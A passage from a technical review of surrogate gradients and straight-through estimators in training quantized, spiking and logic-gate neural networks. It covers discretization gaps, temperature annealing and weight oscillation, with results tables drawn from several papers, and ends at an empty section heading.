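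The theorem is a weaker argument against the identity than it may seem, because leaving a poor minimum is not a defect in itself. At the correct solution, where v = v* and w points along w*, the formula gives zero. The evidence that the identity also leaves good solutions comes from the experiments, which used activations of 2 or 4 bits and full-precision weights. The figures are validation accuracies:

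| Network | Identity | ReLU derivative | Clipped ReLU derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST, 2 bits | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10, 2 bits | 86.6% | 88.7% | 90.9% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 2 bits | 46.5% | 48.1% | 88.4% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 54.2% | 86.6% | 91.2% |

A badly chosen learning rate might explain some of these gaps. To rule that out, Yin and colleagues took the 4-bit ResNet-20 networks trained with the ReLU and clipped ReLU surrogates and continued training them with the identity surrogate at a learning rate of 0.00001. Within 20 epochs, the training loss and validation error had risen significantly. After a further 200 epochs on the normal schedule, the networks were much worse than at the start. Training the 2-bit network with the ReLU derivative was unstable in the same way, though the network drifted away more slowly.

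The shape of the surrogate clearly matters here, but a simple one, the clipped ReLU, worked best. It is a straight line through the steps and is flat at the bottom and the top, where the quantized activation is also flat. Like the STE, it ignores the individual steps. The experiments support matching the range over which the output can change, which is a much weaker requirement than the one in the gradient-error argument.

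### Spiking networks separate shape from scale

The most systematic comparisons of surrogate shapes come from spiking neural networks. A spiking unit accumulates input over time in a variable called the membrane potential. When the potential crosses a threshold, the unit outputs a 1, called a spike, and the potential drops back. Because the unit applies this hard threshold at every time step, training needs a surrogate derivative.

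*Stabilizing Spiking Neuron Training* (2022) writes the surrogate derivative as γ · f(βv), where v is the distance from the threshold. The function f sets the shape, β the sharpness and γ the height. Papers that compare surrogates often change all three at once.

Zenke and Vogels (2021), in *The Remarkable Robustness of Surrogate Gradient Learning for Instilling Complex Function*, varied the shape and sharpness of the surrogate derivative separately. Their main task was to classify artificial spike patterns into ten classes that differed only in spike timing, which a network without a hidden layer could not do. They compared the derivative of a fast sigmoid, the derivative of an ordinary sigmoid and a piecewise linear curve, all with a peak of 1. For the fast sigmoid, they tried many sharpness values, each with a range of learning rates, so a poorly tuned learning rate is unlikely to explain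 the results.

All three shapes reached about the same best accuracy, but the fast sigmoid worked over the widest range of sharpness values and the piecewise linear curve over the narrowest. Setting the sharpness to zero makes the surrogate a constant 1, which is the STE, and accuracy then fell to about the level of a network without hidden units. So the surrogate had to decrease with distance from the threshold.

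Zenke and Vogels compared the surrogate with a peak of 1 against a taller version. In a plain feedforward network, the two did equally well as long as the backward pass ignored the drop in potential after each spike. When gradients also flowed through that drop, the taller surrogate did worse, especially with more layers. When gradients flowed through recurrent connections, which feed a layer's spikes back into the same layer, its accuracy fell to chance even with one hidden layer.

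A likely reason is that in a feedforward network every path back to a given weight passes through the same number of surrogate derivatives. Doubling the surrogate's height then multiplies the gradient for that weight by a constant, which a lower learning rate or Adam can undo. In a recurrent network, the gradient is a sum over paths of many lengths. If each time step multiplies the gradient by 1.2, a path of 100 steps grows by a factor of about 80 million, and if each step multiplies it by 0.8, the same path shrinks to almost zero. Short paths change much less, so no single learning rate can correct both.

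Later papers examine how height, width and threshold depend on each other. *A2SG* (2026) proves that if a symmetric surrogate derivative has a fixed area and falls to zero at a distance d from the threshold, its height must be at least area/(2d) and its steepest slope at least area/(2d²). Halving the width therefore doubles the first bound and quadruples the second.

*Stabilizing Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) considers thresholds that differ between layers. If the surrogate's window has a fixed width, a layer with a very small threshold passes gradients for potentials far from the threshold, while a layer with a very large one passes hardly any. Dividing the potential by the threshold corrects the width, but by the chain rule it also divides the gradient by the threshold, so a threshold of 0.1 makes gradients ten times larger. Two papers could therefore use the same curve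 and get different results because their thresholds differ.

Scale can also change the direction of the gradient. If the surrogate is twice as tall as it should be in each of five hidden layers, the gradient is too large by a factor of 2 in the fifth layer and by a factor of 32 in the first. *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) derives how such errors accumulate with depth as the surrogate's slope increases, and finds that the gradient moves increasingly far from the true direction. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) tests this in a small network of sigmoids, where a true gradient exists, by replacing the sigmoids' derivative in the backward pass with that of a flatter sigmoid. The surrogate gradient and the true gradient can then have opposite signs.

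### Theory since 2025 mostly fixes the shape

Yin and colleagues averaged the loss over infinitely many inputs. *Beyond Discreteness* (Jeong, Xin and Yin, 2025) gave the first guarantees for a finite training set. Its network has two layers. The first has binary weights and threshold units, the second is fixed, and a network of the same form generates the labels. The paper uses the ReLU derivative for the thresholds and the identity for the weights, which fits the evidence that weights and activations need different treatment.

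With n input features, the weights averaged over training converge to the correct ones if the number of examples is proportional to n². For the weights at individual steps, the proof requires a number proportional to n⁴. At n = 100, these are 10,000 and 100 million examples, ignoring constant factors. If the labels are noisy, the weights repeatedly reach the correct values and leave them. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs. In experiments with other distributions, the method failed until Jeong and colleagues normalized the data.

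*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata, 2025) analyzes linear regression with rounded weights and inputs, trained with the identity as the surrogate for rounding. As the number of inputs grows, the random path of training approaches the solution of a differential equation. The equation predicts that the error on new data stays on a plateau for a long time and then drops sharply. The length of the plateau depends on the quantization range, the largest value the rounded numbers can take. Two experiments with the same surrogate but different ranges can therefore have very different errors after the same number of updates.

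Ying studies generalization, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. He measures how much the trained network changes when one of its n training examples is replaced. His proof covers the identity surrogate when the output weights are fixed and the first layer starts at zero. After n² updates, the expected value of the convex loss that this surrogate minimizes is within about 1/√n of the best achievable. Unlike the guarantees of Jeong and colleagues, this result doesn't require Gaussian inputs or labels from a similar network.

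The result is compatible with the instability that Yin and colleagues found, because the settings differ. In Ying's setting, all the hidden units' weight vectors remain copies of one vector, up to sign and a common factor, so the network is only a linear classifier. In Yin's setting, the output weights are also trained. None of the three newer analyses compares different surrogates, so they provide little direct evidence about shape. They identify sample size, input distribution and quantization range as other causes of good or bad results.

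The equivalence theorem also doesn't guarantee that the STE trains weights well, since it implies only that the alternatives are about equally good or bad. Ying cites Bai, Wang and Liberty, who constructed a simple convex problem on which BinaryConnect, a standard STE method for binary weights, fails to converge.

### Gains at 2 to 4 bits

StableQAT is the hardest case for the claim that shape is irrelevant, because it rounds only weights and still reports improvements. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They compared their surrogate with DSQ and with ParetoQ, a recent method that uses the STE. The figures below are average accuracies on eight question-answering and reasoning benchmarks:

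| Model and precision | Learning rate | Training tokens | ParetoQ (STE) | DSQ | StableQAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 4 bits | 0.00001 | 10 billion | 57.2 | 56.5 | 57.9 |
| 1B, 4 bits | 0.0001 | 20 billion | 61.0 | 61.1 | 61.2 |
| 1B, 3 bits | 0.00001 | 10 billion | 38.9 | 38.3 | 45.2 |
| 1B, 3 bits | 0.0002 | 20 billion | 59.6 | 57.4 | 60.1 |
| 1B, 2 bits | 0.0001 | 30 billion | 57.3 | 56.4 | 58.1 |
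| 3B, 3 bits | 0.0001 | 20 billion | 66.5 | 64.5 | 66.9 |
| 3B, 2 bits | 0.0001 | 30 billion | 61.7 | 63.8 | 63.1 |

The paper's largest reported improvement, 6.9 points, is over DSQ. Its largest improvement over the STE is 6.3 points, in the 3-bit run with the low learning rate. That STE run had barely recovered from rounding, since the same model scores 33.8 without further training. With a learning rate 20 times higher and twice as many tokens, the STE gained 20.7 points and StableQAT's lead shrank to 0.6. In the other runs, the lead over the STE is between 0.3 and 1.4 points.

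Chen and colleagues ran the baselines with their recommended hyperparameters and compared all three methods at the same learning rates. Across several learning rates and random seeds, StableQAT had the highest mean and the smallest spread. This is good evidence that StableQAT is less sensitive to the learning rate, which is useful when one training run takes days of GPU time. Because the methods weren't tuned separately, the results don't show how they compare when each uses its own best learning rate.

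StableQAT's surrogate also meets the conditions of the equivalence theorem inside the rounding range, because at A = 0.21 its slope is always positive and has the same form in every bin. For this curve α is about 0.11, so under plain gradient descent StableQAT should behave like the STE with one-ninth the learning rate and different starting weights. For example, a StableQAT weight that starts a quarter of a bin from the centre would correspond to an STE weight that starts 0.43 of a bin from it, close to the boundary. Under Adam, the usual kind of optimizer for language models, the two should train almost alike with the same learning rate and starting weights.

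StableQAT's results conflict with the equivalence theorem. Both concern rounded weights, and the equivalence should become more accurate as the learning rate falls, yet StableQAT's lead was about ten times larger at the lower rate. The results from Yin and colleagues and the spiking-network studies are compatible with the theorem because they concern activations, which it doesn't cover.

Training details may account for this. A learning rate can look small but still be large relative to the bin width, and Adam then no longer cancels the surrogate. Clipping the overall gradient norm, or training the quantizer settings along with the weights, would also affect the two surrogates differently. Two more runs would help distinguish these explanations from a real effect of shape. One would tune the learning rate for the STE, and the other would use plain gradient descent and start the STE from the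 converted weights.

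## How sharpness affects the model once hard decisions are restored

After training with a relaxation, each sigmoid has to be changed back to a step and each softmax to an argmax. This usually changes the model's performance, and the difference is called the discretization gap. A model trained with a surrogate derivative and no noise has no such gap, because its forward pass already used hard decisions during training. Making a relaxation sharper brings it closer to the hard model but weakens the gradients.

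### Hedging

Suppose a unit chooses between two options, which output 0 and 1. With softmax weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the blended output is h = 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 1 = 0.4. If the target is 0.4, the loss ½(h − 0.4)² and its gradient are both zero, so training doesn't change the weights. The hard model keeps only the option with the larger weight, so it outputs 0 and has a loss of 0.08. Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, uses the term hedging for cases like this, where the blend fits the target although neither option does.

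A model can still hedge between two options when the softmax is sharper. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 require a score difference of 0.41 at temperature 1 and 0.041 at temperature 0.1. But the blend is harder to maintain at the lower temperature, because a small change in a score shifts the weights about ten times as far.

In this example, no hard choice would hit the target. In other cases, a perfect hard model exists but argmax doesn't select it. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) shows this with a construction like the following. The prediction is the sum of 100 units, and the target is 1. Each unit puts a weight of 0.99 on "always 0" and 0.01 on "always 1", so the blends add up to 1. Argmax sets every unit to 0, which makes the prediction 0, although a hard model with exactly one unit set to 1 would have been correct.

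Gerlach proves that, with enough units, the weights can come arbitrarily close to 0 and 1 while the error from argmax stays the same. The proof gives no reason to think that ordinary training ends in such a state, but it shows that weights near 0 and 1 do not guarantee a good hard model. A small discretization gap doesn't guarantee one either, because a poor model can perform equally badly before and after conversion.

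### Logic gate networks and the two parts of the gap

Much of the recent research on the gap uses logic gate networks, which *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022) showed how to train by gradient descent. These networks consist of Boolean gates such as AND and XOR, each taking two inputs from the previous layer. They are very fast. In *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran one on a reconfigurable chip, where it classified MNIST digits with 99.38% accuracy, taking 6.48 nanoseconds each.

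There are 16 Boolean functions of two bits, and training has to choose one for every gate. The relaxation works as follows:

1. Replace each function with a formula that also accepts values between 0 and 1. AND becomes ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab.
2. Give each gate 16 trainable scores z₁, …, z₁₆ and turn them into weights wᵢ with a softmax at temperature τ.
3. Output the blend h = Σ wᵢ gᵢ(a, b), where gᵢ is the formula for function i.

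The final layer has one group of gates per class, and the model predicts the class whose group has the largest sum. After training, each gate keeps only the function with the highest score.

Kim splits the discretization gap in two by measuring accuracy at an intermediate stage. The selection gap is the accuracy lost when each blend is replaced by its top-scoring function, which is still computed with the soft formula. The computation gap is the further loss when the true Boolean function replaces that formula. For example, if both inputs to an AND gate are 0.6, the soft formula gives 0.36, while the Boolean gate rounds both inputs to 1 and outputs 1.

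With inputs of exactly 0 or 1, the formulas and the Boolean functions agree, so the computation gap is zero. With the original grey-scale MNIST images, the gap is only a few tenths of a percentage point, because about 91% of the pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Differences between training methods therefore appear in the selection gap.

### Four ways to train the same network

Kim's experiment separately varied whether the forward pass used the soft blend or only the top-scoring function (the hard version), and whether training added Gumbel noise to the scores. The hard version used the softmax's derivative in the backward pass. Adding noise to it gives the straight-through Gumbel-softmax of Jang and colleagues.

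Kim trained each version at temperatures (τ) of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 (sharpness 20 down to 0.5), with three random seeds per setting. The table shows results for six-layer networks with binary inputs. The gaps are selection gaps at τ = 2.0, in percentage points. The peak is the largest gap after the first fifth of training. The accuracy ranges run from the worst temperature to the best.

| Training method | MNIST: peak gap | MNIST: final gap | MNIST: accuracy | CIFAR-10: peak gap | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
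|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, no noise | 24 | 0.6 | 97.2–98.3% | 9 | 50.7–58.2% |
| Soft, noise | 40 | 2.1 | 85.6–97.8% | 0.4 | 52.6–58.0% |
| Hard, no noise | 0 | 0 | 97.1–98.2% | 0 | 50.9–58.1% |
| Hard, noise | 1.1 | 0.0 | 51.0–98.3% | 0.4 | 18.9–58.4% |

Hard selection without noise had no selection gap at any temperature. But all four methods were about equally accurate at their best temperatures, so removing the gap did not by itself produce a better final network. The methods differed in how much accuracy they lost when the temperature was badly chosen.

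The large gaps were also mostly temporary, and they grew with depth. Without noise at τ = 2.0, the soft network's peak gap on MNIST was 0.3 points with four layers, 1.6 with five and 24 with six. With noise, the peaks were 23, 35 and 40. Such gaps matter mainly if training stops too early. The hard network without noise settled after about 500 updates, while the soft network with noise took 15,000 to 38,000.

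### What the gradient formula explains

All four methods use the same formula for the gradient of a gate's score:

dL/dzⱼ = (δ/τ) · wⱼ · (gⱼ − h̄).

Here δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate's output, and h̄ is the blend Σ wᵢgᵢ. The gate outputs h̄ in the soft methods, while in the hard methods h̄ exists only in the backward pass and δ comes from the hard output.

With only two functions to choose from, the formula becomes (δ/τ) · w₁w₂ · (g₁ − g₂). If their scores differ by 1, temperature has the following effect:

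| Temperature | Weight of the leading function | Gradient factor w₁w₂/τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.999999998 | 0.00000004 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 2.0 | 0.62 | 0.12 |

When the forward pass uses hard selection without noise, the temperature affects only the backward pass, because dividing all scores by the same temperature doesn't change which one is largest. The selection gap is zero by construction.

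With soft gates and no noise, the scores of two functions must differ by 5.9 at τ = 2.0 before the leading one has 95% of the weight. Below that difference, the gate outputs a blend that later layers learn to use, so switching to hard gates disrupts all the layers at once. At τ = 0.05, a difference of 0.15 is enough. If the scores start with a standard deviation of about 1, most gates are nearly hard before training begins, which explains why the gap is close to zero at low temperatures.

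In the soft network with noise, the weights change from one forward pass to the next, so the gradient keeps pushing towards different functions and the scores separate more slowly. On MNIST at τ = 1.0, the average weight of the leading function was 45% to 66%, depending on the layer, compared with 75% to 96% without noise. On CIFAR-10, however, the noisy soft network had the smaller peak gap, so this explanation does not cover every case.

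With hard decisions and noise, accuracy on MNIST fell from about 98% to about 50% at τ = 0.05. Kim attributes this to a loop in which training reinforces a function that the noise happened to select. The formula suggests a simpler cause, which is that at such a low temperature one function has almost all the weight in most draws, so those draws give hardly any gradient. Soft Gumbel draws have the same problem.

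However, lowering the temperature doesn't reduce the noise in the forward pass, because it scales the scores and the noise together. The noise stops mattering only when the scores are far apart, and without gradients they don't separate. The measured gap of −40 points fits this account. The network classified about half of the digits correctly with the noise off, but only about 10% with it on, which is no better than chance.

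The failure may also be temporary, a result of slow learning. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, trained the same kind of noisy hard network on CIFAR-10 and reached 56.4% at τ = 0.05, where Kim's network reached only 18.9%. Their network needed about 600,000 updates to come within a percentage point of its best accuracy, but Kim stopped after 60,000. The networks also differed in depth and width, so training time is only one possible explanation.

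### Does noise help by flattening the loss?

Yousefi and colleagues instead attribute the benefit of Gumbel noise to it steering training towards flat regions of the loss. Converting a soft network to a hard one changes its effective parameters. Even a small change can raise the loss a lot if the loss is sharply curved around the trained solution, but raises it little if the region is flat. Noise favours flat regions because it makes the network train on many slightly different parameter settings at once.

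They support this with an expansion of the average loss. Let f be the loss as a function of one gate's scaled scores z/τ. Gumbel noise has a variance of π²/6, and dividing the scores by τ divides that variance by τ². Averaging f over the noise then gives, to second order,

average loss ≈ f(z/τ) + (π²/(12τ²)) · tr(H).

The trace tr(H) is the sum of the second derivatives of f with respect to the scores, a measure of curvature. Training on the noisy loss therefore also penalizes curvature, and the penalty is larger at lower temperatures.

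The CIFAR-10 experiments support this explanation. After soft training without noise, 12-layer networks lost up to 3 points of accuracy when converted to hard gates. Training with both noise and a hard forward pass cut the gap between soft and hard accuracy by 98% and reached the soft network's best accuracy 4.5 times faster. Noise alone narrowed the gap, and adding the hard forward pass narrowed it further. In the soft network, 49.8% of the gates still had weights about as spread out as those of an untrained gate, compared with none in the noisy one. In Kim's CIFAR-10 experiments, adding noise to the soft network also lowered its peak gap from 9 points to 0.4.

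On MNIST, however, the same noise raised the soft network's peak gap from 24 points to 40, while the hard network's gap with noise peaked at 1.1 points. If flattening were the main cause, two networks with identical noise should not differ this much. But the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.093), because there were only three seeds and the soft network's gap varied widely between runs.

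The temperature sweep by Yousefi and colleagues is further evidence against flattening as the main cause. The factor 1/τ² is 40,000 times larger at τ = 0.01 than at τ = 2.0, yet their noisy hard networks had a small gap at every temperature in that range. The second-order expansion is also accurate only when the scaled noise is small, and at τ = 0.1 the noise on the scaled scores has a standard deviation of about 13, which is far too large. Yousefi and colleagues measured negative curvature traces, so a lower trace does not necessarily mean a flatter surface.

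The hard forward pass therefore removes the selection gap with or without noise. Noise has a separate effect that can help or hurt, depending on the task and the network. Yousefi and colleagues did not include a 12-layer hard network trained without noise, which would show how much the noise adds.

*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) attributes both the vanishing gradients and the errors after conversion to hard gates to the use of 16 scores per gate. Its alternative needs a quarter as many parameters and converges in 8.5 times fewer training steps.

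### Sharpening and freezing during training

A common remedy is annealing, which means starting with a soft model and gradually sharpening it. Early in training, many options get a gradient, and by the end the model is almost hard. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues, 2026) uses annealing to learn which earlier gates each gate should connect to, lowering the softmax temperature to 0.0001 over training. At that temperature, a connection whose score is 0.001 higher than another's gets 22,000 times the weight.

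They also train lookup tables, which store one output bit for every combination of inputs. Each entry is a sigmoid σ(βW), where W is a trainable number that starts between −1 and 1. The sharpness β starts small and rises until the entries are nearly 0 or 1. Networks with two layers of 2,000 tables reached 98.88% on MNIST. For deep logic gate networks with fully trainable connections, they combined a hard forward pass with a high learning rate and removed gates with constant output. Together, these measures kept training stable up to ten layers.

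The main difficulty with annealing is timing. If the temperature falls too early, any option scoring below the top one gets almost no gradient and the model keeps its early choices, while a late drop leaves the model little time to adapt to hard decisions.

Wang and colleagues convert the network one layer at a time. Once the spread of a layer's weights stops changing, they replace the layer with hard gates and stop training it, so later layers learn from its hard outputs. On CIFAR-10, this raised the final accuracy of their smallest network from 60.7% to 62.9% and of the next larger one from 65.3% to 66.9%. Converting a layer every 10,000 steps did almost as well (62.2% and 66.6%). Converting more layers during training reduced the gap further, but converting all of them did not give the best accuracy, probably because it left too little capacity for learning.

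### Separate temperatures for the two passes

When the forward pass samples a hard option, one temperature can control how random the choice is and another can control the spread of the gradient. Shah, Yan and colleagues call these the forward temperature τ_f and the backward temperature τ_b in *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2026). The forward pass draws an option from softmax(z/τ_f), and the backward pass uses the derivative of softmax(z/τ_b).

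Suppose two scores differ by 1. At a forward temperature of 0.1, the unit almost always picks the higher one. If the backward temperature is also 0.1, the gradient factor is 0.00045. Raising the backward temperature to 2.0 makes that factor about 260 times larger without changing the forward choice.

The best settings differed considerably between tasks:

| Task | Best forward temperature | Best backward temperature |
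|---|---|---|
| Random binary units, clothing images | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Autoencoder with 8-way codes, MNIST | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Logic gate network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

In the binary network, 11% of the units received a negligible gradient at the end of training, compared with 47% with a single shared temperature and 60% with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. The autoencoder needed a high forward temperature to explore its codes, but this made the gradients noisier.

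Using two temperatures instead of one adds a setting to tune. Shah and colleagues searched a full grid of temperature pairs for the binary network, but for the other tasks they tuned one temperature and then the other. If a grid includes every shared-temperature setting, its best pair will always do at least as well as the best shared setting on the validation data used to choose it, so part of the advantage may come from the larger search.

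Separate temperatures also allow the noise alone to be annealed. Multiplying the Gumbel noise by a factor s before the argmax is the same as sampling at a forward temperature of s, so lowering s during training gradually makes random choices deterministic, while the backward temperature can stay high enough for learning. Shah and colleagues kept both temperatures constant and left such schedules to future work.

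Kim's method, called CAGE, instead adjusts the backward temperature automatically. It measures confidence c, the average weight of the leading function across all gates, with the weights computed at temperature 1. For 16 functions, the rule is

τ_b = 3.0 − 2.5 · (c − 1/16)/(1 − 1/16),

where c is a running average. At a confidence of 0.25, typical for the start of training, the temperature is 2.5. At 0.9 it is about 0.8. Uncertain gates therefore spread their gradient over many functions, and the gradient narrows as they settle.

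With this rule, the noisy hard network's worst accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 18.9% to 58.0%, while its best accuracy barely changed, from 58.4% to 58.6%. The published rule calculates the temperature from fixed limits of 0.5 and 3.0, so it is largely insensitive by design to the temperatures in Kim's sweep. In practice, this means nobody has to find a good temperature by trial and error.

Gerlach compared several of these remedies on CIFAR-10 using two families of logic gate networks, each in a small and a medium size. The figures are final accuracies of the hard networks, with standard deviations of up to 0.9 points across seeds:

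| Method | Compact, small | Compact, medium | Tree, small | Tree, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft training, argmax at the end | 64.6% | 67.7% | 59.3% | 70.5% |
| CAGE | 63.3% | 68.2% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Freezing layer by layer | 64.1% | 67.7% | 60.6% | 71.4% |
| Freezing all gates at once | 66.4% | 69.3% | 60.5% | 71.2% |

CAGE has no selection gap, but it did only slightly better than plain soft training on three networks and did worse on one. Freezing layer by layer did not help the compact networks here, but the small one reached 66.0% with this method when the connections between gates also stopped changing. Gerlach concludes that exposing a network to hard computation during training matters more than a finely tuned schedule. The success of freezing all gates at once only partly supports this, because a network with fixed gates has little left to adapt.

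### From small images to larger models

A model that makes the same hard selection in training and in use has no selection gap, whatever its size. In *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a hard forward pass in networks of up to 150 layers, including on CIFAR-100. But networks with random connections gained little from extra layers. Accuracy kept rising with depth only after they gave each gate one input directly from the image and the other from a single gate in the previous layer.

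The measured sizes of the gap generalize much less well. Mommen and colleagues report that converting a standard logic gate network to hard decisions lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 points on MNIST, whereas the 12-layer networks of Yousefi and colleagues lost up to 3 points on CIFAR-10. In Kim's experiment, even the effect of noise on soft networks reversed between the two datasets. A temperature that works well for one task is therefore a poor guide to what will work for another.

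Logic gate networks are still weak on harder images. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Wang and colleagues' best network reached 23.5% accuracy. Kim suggests that the same principle applies to neural architecture search, which chooses the operations in a network, and to mixture-of-experts models, but did not test either. Many large mixture-of-experts models already avoid the selection gap because they choose their experts with the same hard rule in training and in use.

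## Oscillating weights and useful bias in quantized networks

A network trained with rounded weights has no discretization gap, but some of those weights never settle. In quantization-aware training (QAT) with the straight-through estimator (STE), the derivative of the loss at the rounded weight Q(w) updates the latent weight w:

w ← w − η · L′(Q(w)).

The gradient at the rounded weight differs systematically from the gradient at the latent weight. This bias can make weights jump back and forth between two levels, but it can also steer a network away from a bad rounding.

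### Why a weight jumps between two levels

Take a single weight with the loss ½(Q(w) − 0.4)² and whole numbers as levels. The gradient is −0.4 when the weight rounds to 0 and +0.6 when it rounds to 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, training goes round in a circle:

| Update | Latent weight | Rounded weight | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.4 |
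| 3 | 0.49 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0 | −0.4 |

The latent weight hovers around 0.5 and rounds to 1 in 40% of the steps, so the rounded weight averages 0.4, which is the target. But a deployed network has only one value for the weight. Depending on when training stops, that value is either 0, with a loss of 0.08, or 1, with a loss of 0.18.

A lower learning rate doesn't stop the oscillation. At 0.001 the latent weight moves by only 0.0004 or 0.0006 per update, but it crosses the boundary just as often, and the rounded weight still jumps by a whole level. *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* (Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2022) shows this for a similar one-weight problem. Two other surrogate derivatives tested in the paper, including the tanh staircase of *Differentiable Soft Quantization*, changed the size of the latent weight's swings but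 did not stop them. For a rounded weight, a positive surrogate derivative only affects how fast the latent weight moves, so the gradient still changes sign at the boundary.

Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan (2025), in *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization*, split the gradient into two parts. For the one-weight example,

L′(Q(w)) = (w − 0.4) − (w − Q(w)).

The first part is the ordinary gradient at the latent weight. The second is the negated rounding error, which pushes the weight away from the centre of its rounding bin towards the nearest boundary. At w = 0.45 the two parts are 0.05 and −0.45. Ordinary training would lower the weight to 0.4, but the second part is much larger in magnitude and drives it up to the boundary.

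### What oscillation does to a network

Nagel and colleagues count an oscillation when a rounded weight changes in the opposite direction to its previous change. They trained MobileNetV2, a small image network, on ImageNet with 3-bit weights. At the end of training, 4.93% of the weights were oscillating more than once in 200 updates.

Most of the immediate loss of accuracy came through batch normalization, which rescales each channel of a layer's output by its mean and variance. During training, the network keeps running averages of these statistics to use at inference. When rounded weights keep jumping, the averages no longer match the final weights. Recomputing the statistics on a small amount of data after training raised accuracy from 64.97% to 69.50% and cut the standard deviation across three seeds from 1.23 points to 0.04. The gain was 2 points with 4-bit weights and 0.1 with 8-bit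 weights.

ResNet-18 gained less than 0.1 points from the same repair, even at 3 bits. MobileNetV2 is more vulnerable because in some of its layers each output channel depends on only a few weights, so a single jump noticeably shifts the channel's output. In layers with many weights per channel, the jumps largely average out.

Recomputing the statistics doesn't undo all the damage from oscillation. Nagel and colleagues took the trained 3-bit network and redrew each oscillating weight at random from its two levels, in proportion to the time it had spent at each. The resulting networks had an average training loss of 1.355, against 1.357 for the original, so training had set the oscillating weights no better than a random draw. Choosing their levels with an adapted version of AdaRound lowered the loss to 1.307 and raised accuracy to 70.12%.

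### Damping, freezing and resetting

Damping adds a penalty λ(w − Q(w))² to the loss, which pulls each latent weight towards the centre of its bin. In the one-weight example, the gradient at level 0 becomes −0.4 + 2λw. This is zero at w = 0.2/λ, so for any λ above 0.4 the weight settles before reaching the boundary. But if λ exceeds 0.6, a weight that starts at level 1 also gets stuck there, even though level 0 is better.

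Freezing is more selective. Nagel and colleagues track how often each weight oscillates, and once a weight exceeds a threshold, they fix it for the rest of training at the level where it has spent the most time. The results below are for MobileNetV2 with 3-bit weights, after recomputing the batch-normalization statistics:

| Method | Accuracy | Weights still oscillating |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 69.50% | 4.93% |
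| Constant damping, λ = 0.001 | 69.96% | 0.21% |
| Constant damping, λ = 0.01 | 68.57% | 0.01% |
| Damping that rises to 0.001 | 70.37% | 1.63% |
| Freezing with a gradually stricter threshold | 70.33% | 0.04% |

Strong constant damping removed nearly all the oscillation but gave the worst accuracy, because it also held back weights that still needed to change level. Damping lengthened training by about a third, while freezing took almost no extra computation. When activations were also rounded to 3 bits, damping reached 67.8% accuracy and freezing 67.6%. A standard QAT method reached 65.3%, a figure Nagel and colleagues took from another paper.

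Later researchers found the same problem in larger models with 4-bit number formats. In *Oscillation-Reduced MXFP4 Training for Vision Transformers* (2025), the rounded weights kept changing quickly at the end of training, while the weights of full-precision models had almost stopped changing. In *TetraJet-v2* (2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues observed that more and more weights in language models gather near the rounding boundaries as the learning rate falls. They flag a weight when its rounded value travels much farther than its latent value. In the one-weight example above, it travels about 17 times as far. Their method then resets the latent weight to the centre of its current bin, which does not immediately change the rounded network.

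Unlike a frozen weight, a reset weight can still move later. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the example weight would take 12,500 updates to get from 0 back to the boundary, so a late reset may well last until training ends. But the reset keeps whichever level the weight is at, which in the example is the worse one 40% of the time, whereas freezing picks the more frequent level.

*Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a simplified version of this reset to a language model with 20 billion parameters. The validation loss was 3.3283 in the usual 16-bit format, 3.3418 in 4 bits without resets and 3.3350 in 4 bits with them, so the resets closed half the gap. They also reduced the extra steps that 4-bit training needed to reach a target loss, compared with 16-bit training, from 20% to 5%. These percentages are coarse because the researchers checked the loss only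 every 768 steps, about 5% of the run. They simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on ordinary hardware, so the experiment doesn't show any saving in time. A smoother surrogate derivative had looked better in tests of single operations but brought no benefit over the whole run.

All these remedies need tuning, and Yang and Aamodt (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution*, measured how much the settings matter. On a small regression problem, the plain STE had an error of 0.081. Damping lowered it to 0.030 with a good setting and raised it to 0.375 with a bad one. Freezing gave an error of 0.059 with a good setting and 2.08 with a bad one. The measured oscillation was zero with the bad settings, so oscillation alone is a poor guide to how well a remedy works.

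Yang and Aamodt's own method has nothing to tune. After each update, it ranks all the weights in a layer and replaces each one with the value of the same rank in a bell curve centred on zero. Weights then cannot pile up at a boundary, because the number of weights near any value is fixed. They trained language models of up to 610 million parameters from scratch, with weights and activations of 1 or 2 bits. The method lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, in 98 of 99 comparisons, by 2.5 points on average, and added about 4% to the training time. In short training runs on little data, oscillation was milder and the gains were small and inconsistent.

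### How rounding error can steer a network back

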